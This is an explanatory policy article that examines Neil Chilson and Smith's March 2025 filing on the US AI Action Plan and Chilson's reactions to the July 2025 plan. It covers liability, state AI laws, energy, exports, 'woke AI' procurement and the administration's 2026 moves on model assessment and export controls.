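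Their example was New York's law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The state punishes people who create and distribute harmful ones, not the companies that developed the image models. That seems right when someone uses an ordinary image generator to humiliate a neighbor. The example supports sparing the developer, but because the culprit is the user, it does little to show whether the deployer, the company whose app the user opened, should be liable instead.

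They wanted the Justice Department to intervene in lawsuits to argue that liability should fall on "the most proximate cause of harm", and the FTC to distinguish developers from deployers in its cases. They also wanted regulators of particular industries, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, to say that their authority covers applications but not the underlying general-purpose model.

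There is also a good case for developer liability. A standard principle in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, assigns the cost of an accident to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For some harms, this is plainly the developer. Suppose a model regularly gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and a thousand small companies have built health apps on it. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and can fix the model once for everybody. An app company that rents access may be unable to inspect or retrain the model, and may have too little money to compensate anyone it injures.

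American product law already divides responsibility along these lines. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component is defective, but not merely because another company used a sound one in a defective product. The filing's argument is persuasive for misuse that a developer had no good way to prevent, but much less so for flaws in the model. Tort law also allows an injury to have several proximate causes, so singling out the "most proximate" one would narrow the law, not just clarify it. The distinction between developer and deployer doesn't help a company such as OpenAI when it offers its own model to the public as ChatGPT, because it is then both.

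### Data and energy

In the filing's short and mostly uncontroversial section on data, Chilson and Smith proposed that the government inventory its unstructured data (text, images, audio and the like), release for AI training whatever raises no privacy or security problem, and digitize the National Archives. They also wanted to require open publication of all government-funded research and bar federal websites from blocking automated data collection.

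Smith leads the institute's energy work, and energy takes up nearly half of the proposals. The two authors' best evidence was the Texas grid, which added 25 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023. PJM, the grid in the eastern states that came next, added 15. They called the Texas figure "almost double" PJM's, but it is about two-thirds more. They credited Texas for connecting new plants quickly and cutting their output when the lines are full, while other grids first require long studies and expensive upgrades. They wanted other grids to connect new plants and large new customers, such as data centers, within a year, and asked for faster environmental reviews and looser rules on nuclear power.

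### Executive power in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Chilson criticized President Biden for acting without Congress. A year later, he and Smith wrote that the United States must respond to threats to its lead in AI with "muscular executive action".

He can defend himself with the distinction he drew in 2024 between directing agencies and imposing duties on private companies. White House review of agency rules, a new name for AISI and an inventory of federal data require nothing of any company. The White House had also asked what should go into a presidential plan, so he proposed things a president could do. When he testified before the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust panel less than three weeks later, he asked Congress for preemption, the right to compute and the limits on liability. He had also said on Onward in December that "real regimes" have to come from Congress.

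This defense covers much of the filing, but not Chilson's broader 2024 argument that reshaping the whole government's role on one domestic subject is "traditionally and constitutionally Congress's job". An order that declares a single national approach to AI, and has half a dozen departments enforce it through their budgets, comes close to doing that.

The biggest problem is using broadband grants to discourage state AI laws. Congress decides what federal grants are for and what states must do to get them, and it created the broadband program to connect homes and businesses to the internet. Agencies have some discretion over grants, but they can't add a condition that the statute doesn't support. During his first term, Trump tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in *City and County of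 San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) because Congress had not authorized it. Chilson made essentially the same argument against Biden.

The exemption for contractors has a somewhat better basis. States can't freely obstruct the federal government's work, and in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court recognized a defense against state-law claims for military contractors that build to government-approved specifications. But courts apply such protections to particular conflicts. A president who declares a private company exempt from state law is claiming a power that normally comes from a statute, even when he uses it to lift a burden rather than impose one.

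A smaller inconsistency concerns independent regulators. In 2024 Chilson had acknowledged the FTC's nominal independence, but in the filing he and Smith asked Trump to "direct" it, along with the commissions that oversee electricity and nuclear power. Trump had claimed closer control over such bodies in an order the month before, so they were asking him to use a power he already claimed.

Party loyalty doesn't explain all of this, because Chilson has also criticized a Republican president for acting alone. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Two days later, Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, suggested that the country might be heading for something far worse than formal licensing. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc'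 AI regulation* quotes their objection to "arbitrary, unexplained" use of the power. But in this case the president was restricting an AI company, as Biden had, whereas the filing mostly asked a president to remove restrictions. Chilson has been more consistent about how much government should regulate AI than about which branch should decide.

### The filing among 10,000 comments

The filing is good evidence of what Chilson and Smith wanted in March 2025, but a matching idea in the plan four months later would not show that officials got it from them. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, many from companies and groups that also wanted fewer state laws and faster permits. Chilson and Smith themselves cited a paper from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on the roles of Congress and the states. They also allowed the government to reuse their text "without attribution",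 so officials could borrow from it without saying so.

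## His assessment of the July 2025 AI Action Plan

Chilson gave his fullest assessment of the plan in an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas, recorded within hours of the plan's release (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025). He shared the panel with Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. The published transcript is machine-generated and contains some wrong words.

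When the host, Kevin Frazier, asked for a tweet-length reaction, Chilson said the plan continued the administration's pivot from its predecessor's "risk fearing approach" and treated AI as a "giant opportunity" for the country to seize. He also discussed the plan with Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House. According to Gingrich 360, which produces the show, they talked about AI's promise in healthcare and defense, Taiwan's importance in making chips, and the difficulties of regulation, particularly in Europe.

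Many people who worry more about AI's dangers than Chilson does also liked the plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that almost everyone its writer had spoken to that week was pleasantly surprised, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising".

The plan called for government experts to evaluate whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also called for requiring federally funded research institutions to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. Biden had also asked for DNA screening, but the plan was stricter because it called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. Chilson's word "pivot" describes the plan's tone and its approach to domestic regulation better than it describes these measures.

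### Money for states with AI laws

The White House recommended that agencies with discretionary funding for AI "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when they award it, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also says the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

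Chilson thought the recommendation was too weak. He called it "pretty soft", said there was "a lot of squishiness in it", and suggested that anyone objecting loudly to it should read the wording. He also noticed that it borrowed language from the Senate's version of a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have used federal broadband money to get states to pause enforcement.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, also linked the plan to the moratorium but drew the opposite conclusion. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the plan brought back elements of the "widely unpopular" measure just after the Senate had voted it down 99–1.

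The wording mostly supports Chilson. Suppose a federal grant pays hospitals to try AI software that reads scans, and a state bans such software. The agency could reasonably say that the ban would waste the grant. It would have much more trouble justifying a refusal on the grounds that the state regulates deepfakes in political advertising. Tying the state's law to the particular grant also makes the recommendation easier to defend legally than the March filing's proposal to make states ineligible for broadband funds, so some of the softness that Chilson disliked is probably what makes the recommendation lawful.

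EPIC still has a point about the effect on legislatures. A state can't easily predict how an agency will judge its "regulatory climate", and it may drop a bill to be safe. Chilson made much the same argument in 2024 about how companies respond to federal guidance.

The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Chilson, a former telecommunications lawyer, said he did not fully understand this provision. The transcript has "FTC" here, but he almost certainly meant the FCC, because he then contrasted the provision with the one about the FTC.

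### The review of FTC cases

The FTC provision interested Chilson because he had worked at the commission. It provides for a review of all investigations that the commission opened under Biden, to make sure they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also provides for a review of existing orders and settlements, with the aim of changing or cancelling those that burden AI.

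He called this a repudiation of the previous FTC. He also noted that the first part covers more than an investigation's immediate effects, because an investigation could do no harm to AI itself and still rest on a legal theory that would hurt AI companies later. The second part could apply widely because, he said, all the major technology companies are under some consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts restrictions that the FTC enforces.

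But he could not tell what would come of it, and he pointed out that Trump's FTC was not especially friendly to technology companies either. The text gives some support for his uncertainty, because this recommendation, unlike most of the neighboring ones, does not name a lead agency.

### Open models, adoption and the building trades

Chilson was happiest about the plan's support for open-source AI, which he found "very gratifying" and said had not been "a foregone conclusion". The White House called open models valuable to startups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". This addressed the concern in his 2024 testimony that new rules would burden open projects.

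The five specific recommendations are less substantial than the statement of policy. Three would give researchers and startups better access to computing power, data and models, and one calls for a federal research strategy. Only the last is specifically about openness. It would have a Commerce Department agency encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

He also praised the plan's attention to adoption. The White House argued that the main bottleneck is often the slow uptake of AI in large organizations, especially in fields such as healthcare, rather than a lack of good models. When Frazier described adoption as something to work out after more powerful systems arrived, Chilson disagreed. He said that even if development stopped that day, spreading existing products through the economy would still bring "a huge amount of benefit." In a 2026 conversation with Gingrich,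 which Gingrich 360 published as an edited transcript, Chilson again stressed adoption, saying that China was concentrating on deploying "good enough" models at scale and might integrate AI into its economy faster than the United States.

Frazier was skeptical about the plan's approach to jobs because governments have promised for decades to retrain workers. Chilson conceded that many details were missing, but he considered the plan's program to train electricians, heating and cooling technicians and others to build data centers and power plants fairly new. "Those are new jobs," he said, contrasting the program with retraining people whose work AI has taken over. Fist added that the word "immigration" does not appear in the plan, although by his institute's count more than half of the top AI startups of the previous two years had an immigrant co-founder.

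### Exports and industrial policy

Chilson saw the export program as one of the sharpest breaks with Biden. He called Biden's "diffusion" rule on advanced chips "kind of an anti-diffusion rule" because it restricted many friendly countries. He said that under the new plan those countries would get the full range of American AI without having to beg for chips, and that China would supply them if the United States did not.

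He had a reservation about the method, which he called "pretty managed trade". Groups of companies would propose packages of hardware, models and applications, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Several other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would then help arrange deals that met government-approved security requirements. Chilson saw "a lot of potential for micromanagement" at each step. He allowed that the control might serve the goal Egan had just defended of exporting American AI widely while staying careful about the most advanced chips.

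Chilson overstated the difference when he said the plan took "the exact opposite position" from Biden's. The White House also wanted new controls on components for chipmaking machines, ways to check where advanced chips end up, and tariffs or other pressure on allies that do not follow American restrictions. Chilson did not discuss these on the panel. In the 2026 interview, he warned that aggressive export controls encourage China to build an independent supply chain and eventually sell its products around the world.

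The libertarian magazine Reason was harsher about government direction of the industry. Its article *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation* welcomes the deregulation but attacks the research strategy, the manufacturing subsidies and the money for training. The article argues that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and that federal subsidies crowd out that kind of spending. It calls the training plans "doomed", whereas Chilson had said their goal was hard to disagree with.

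Reason's objection seems stronger for research and chips than for the trades. A company that pays to train an electrician may lose that electrician to a competitor, so private firms have some incentive to train too few.

The White House listed Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) as one of the funding sources for new manufacturing technology. Chilson's 2024 complaint about Biden's use of the DPA does not apply here, because he had said that Title III was for paying to expand production.

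### "Woke AI"

The White House recommended that the government buy only from developers of large language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Based on advance reporting, Chilson had expected this issue to take up more of the plan. He pointed out that the word "bias" appears only twice.

Chilson emphasized the words "top-down", which he took to mean that the administration objected to developers "putting their thumb on the scale". He did not think it was trying to remove every slant that a model picks up from its training data, which he considered impossible. He said slant added by developers is often easier to find and fix because they tend to add it through direct instructions to a finished model. His example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose recent misbehavior was relatively easy to trace to its instructions.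 As a "big First Amendment guy", he felt "a little less heartburn" about this narrower aim.

The other panelists were less reassured. Fist said that developers cannot reliably make a model stick to any definition of objectivity. Brandt asked who would decide what is true. The plan also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its guide to AI risks, and she found it ironic to promote free speech with "a government list" of banned words.

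Chilson also had some doubts, and at the end of the episode he said the coming executive order was worth watching because the administration could pursue its goals in constitutional ways or in "very unconstitutional ways". Trump signed it the same day, along with one on exports and another on data centers, according to Cooper, Klapper and colleagues in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. After reading it, Chilson told Reason that its principles applied only to models the government buys, and that this "solves most of the concerns everyone was worried about".

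Others read the limit the same way. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls a passage where Trump wrote that Washington should be slow to regulate how commercial models work a promising sign. But in *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually agrees with Chilson, still saw a risk of government overreach.

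"Most" was probably the right word. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but a company may not want to maintain one model for federal agencies and another for everyone else. In that case, a purchasing rule also changes what the public gets.

### Safety tests, and what happens after a bad result

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Chilson said the center was "clearly sticking around" and would have a lot of work. The plan gives it a role in more than a dozen recommendations. Fist said the center had about 20 people and a "shoestring budget".

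The new name was close to the one Chilson and Smith had proposed in March. They had also wanted the institute "depoliticized", but the plan did less to meet that goal. One of CAISI's tasks is to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, which may be useful but is hardly the neutral work of a standards body.

Brandt liked the investment in testing but asked what the government would do when a test showed that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Leading companies had promised to hold back such a model unless they had sufficient safeguards, but nobody had agreed on what was sufficient or who should decide. She thought the country might have to face this question within about two years.

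Chilson did not address Brandt's question, which was about a decision made before the developer releases the model to anyone. The March filing offers little help here because it called for rules on uses of AI, not on the models themselves.

### Energy and copyright

The White House wanted to connect "reliable, dispatchable power sources" to the grid as quickly as possible. Operators can turn up dispatchable plants, such as gas plants, on demand. The White House also backed advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion, and wanted to stop the "premature" closure of existing plants.

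E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* notes that the plan does not mention wind and solar power. According to federal figures, wind, solar and batteries supplied more than 80% of new generation in 2024. The omission conflicts with Chilson and Smith's earlier request for faster permits for energy "of all kinds" and from "any fuel source", but Chilson did not mention it on the panel. The Texas grid, which they held up as a model, had grown largely by adding wind, solar and batteries.

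The plan also omits copyright, although AI developers badly want to know whether they may train on protected works. Egan thought the subject was too contentious. Chilson suggested it was also because the executive branch has few ways to influence copyright beyond asking for a report.

### The March filing and the plan

| Asked for in March | In the July plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename AISI and keep it within NIST | CAISI, already renamed in June | Adopted, with a slightly different name |
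| Let agencies use one another's exemptions from environmental review | The same "where possible", plus new exemptions for data centers | Adopted |
| Refocus agencies' chief AI officers on using AI | Their council leads coordination on adoption | Adopted |
| Deny federal funds to states with certain AI laws | Agencies weigh state rules when awarding discretionary AI money | Partly adopted |
| White House review of every proposed AI rule | A search for existing rules to revise or repeal | Partly adopted |
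| One sandbox spanning federal agencies | Sandboxes or "Centers of Excellence" around the country | Partly adopted |
| Inventory and release unstructured federal data | Better access to scientific and statistical data | Partly adopted |
| Connect new power plants and large customers within a year | Faster connection for dispatchable plants, with no deadline | Partly adopted |
| Ask Congress for preemption, a safe harbor and a right to compute | Nothing | Absent |
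| Support a lawsuit against state AI laws | Nothing | Absent |
| Put liability on deployers, not developers | Nothing direct, though the FTC review covers theories of liability | Absent |
| Replace the radiation model used in nuclear regulation | Only general support for nuclear power | Absent |

The plan matches the filing most closely on permits and on how government is organized and run. It matches least on state laws and liability, which were the most ambitious parts of the AI half of the filing. Much of what Chilson praised on the panel, such as the export program and electrician training, was not in the filing. The nuclear row makes the gap look larger than it is, because Trump had already told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May to reconsider its radiation model.

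### Whether the plan has "far fewer directives"

When Frazier worried that agencies lacked the staff for so many tasks, Chilson replied that the plan was "quite a bit smaller" than Biden's order and had "far fewer directives". He joked that agencies might have some resources left over.

Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) counted more than 90 policies in the plan, about a third fewer than the 136 deliverables Chilson had counted in Biden's order. The two counts use different units, however. Chilson counted individual products, such as a report or a guidance document, while a single item in the plan can be very broad. One recommendation is for the Office of Management and Budget to work with every federal agency to find and change rules, guidance and policy statements that hinder AI.

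His claim is easier to defend if he meant commands. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the plan does not formally bind even the agencies. Fist saw this as a weakness, saying that a recommendation was very unlikely to be carried out unless an executive order made it a mandatory task with a deadline.

### What the administration did next

Trump's order of December 11, 2025, gave Chilson more of what he wanted on state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge those laws on preemption, commerce clause and other constitutional grounds, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, Baker Botts reported. The order went further than the March filing, which had asked the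 department only to back a private lawsuit. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025) adds that Trump also moved to restrict broadband grants to states with laws the administration objects to. The filing had proposed this too, but the plan had left it vague.

In June 2026, the administration issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

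Ten days after that report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. In July the head of the bureau that runs export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the temporary measure and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

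Biden's reporting requirements never required companies to get a license. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the new arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework for the supposedly voluntary assessments, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Chilson objected to the action against Anthropic in a June 14 article he wrote with Adam Thierer. He had earlier talked to Gingrich about a separate dispute over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. He said then that companies may always refuse to sell to the government, but that decisions about the use of force belong to elected leaders and military officials.

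These events also tested Chilson's prediction to Frazier on the panel that Washington's embrace of AI would stick "for a while" because of rivalry with China. Less than a year later, R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quoted Thierer on a "vibe shift" in the administration. The rivalry had continued, but fear of foreign rivals can justify restricting American models as easily as promoting them.

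Chilson had only hours to read the plan before the panel, and some of his answers were provisional. He was still working out the FCC and FTC provisions, and the text of the procurement order soon eased his worry about "woke AI". But his priorities were already clear. When Frazier asked each guest what they would watch most closely, Chilson began with how the federal government would implement the provisions on state laws.
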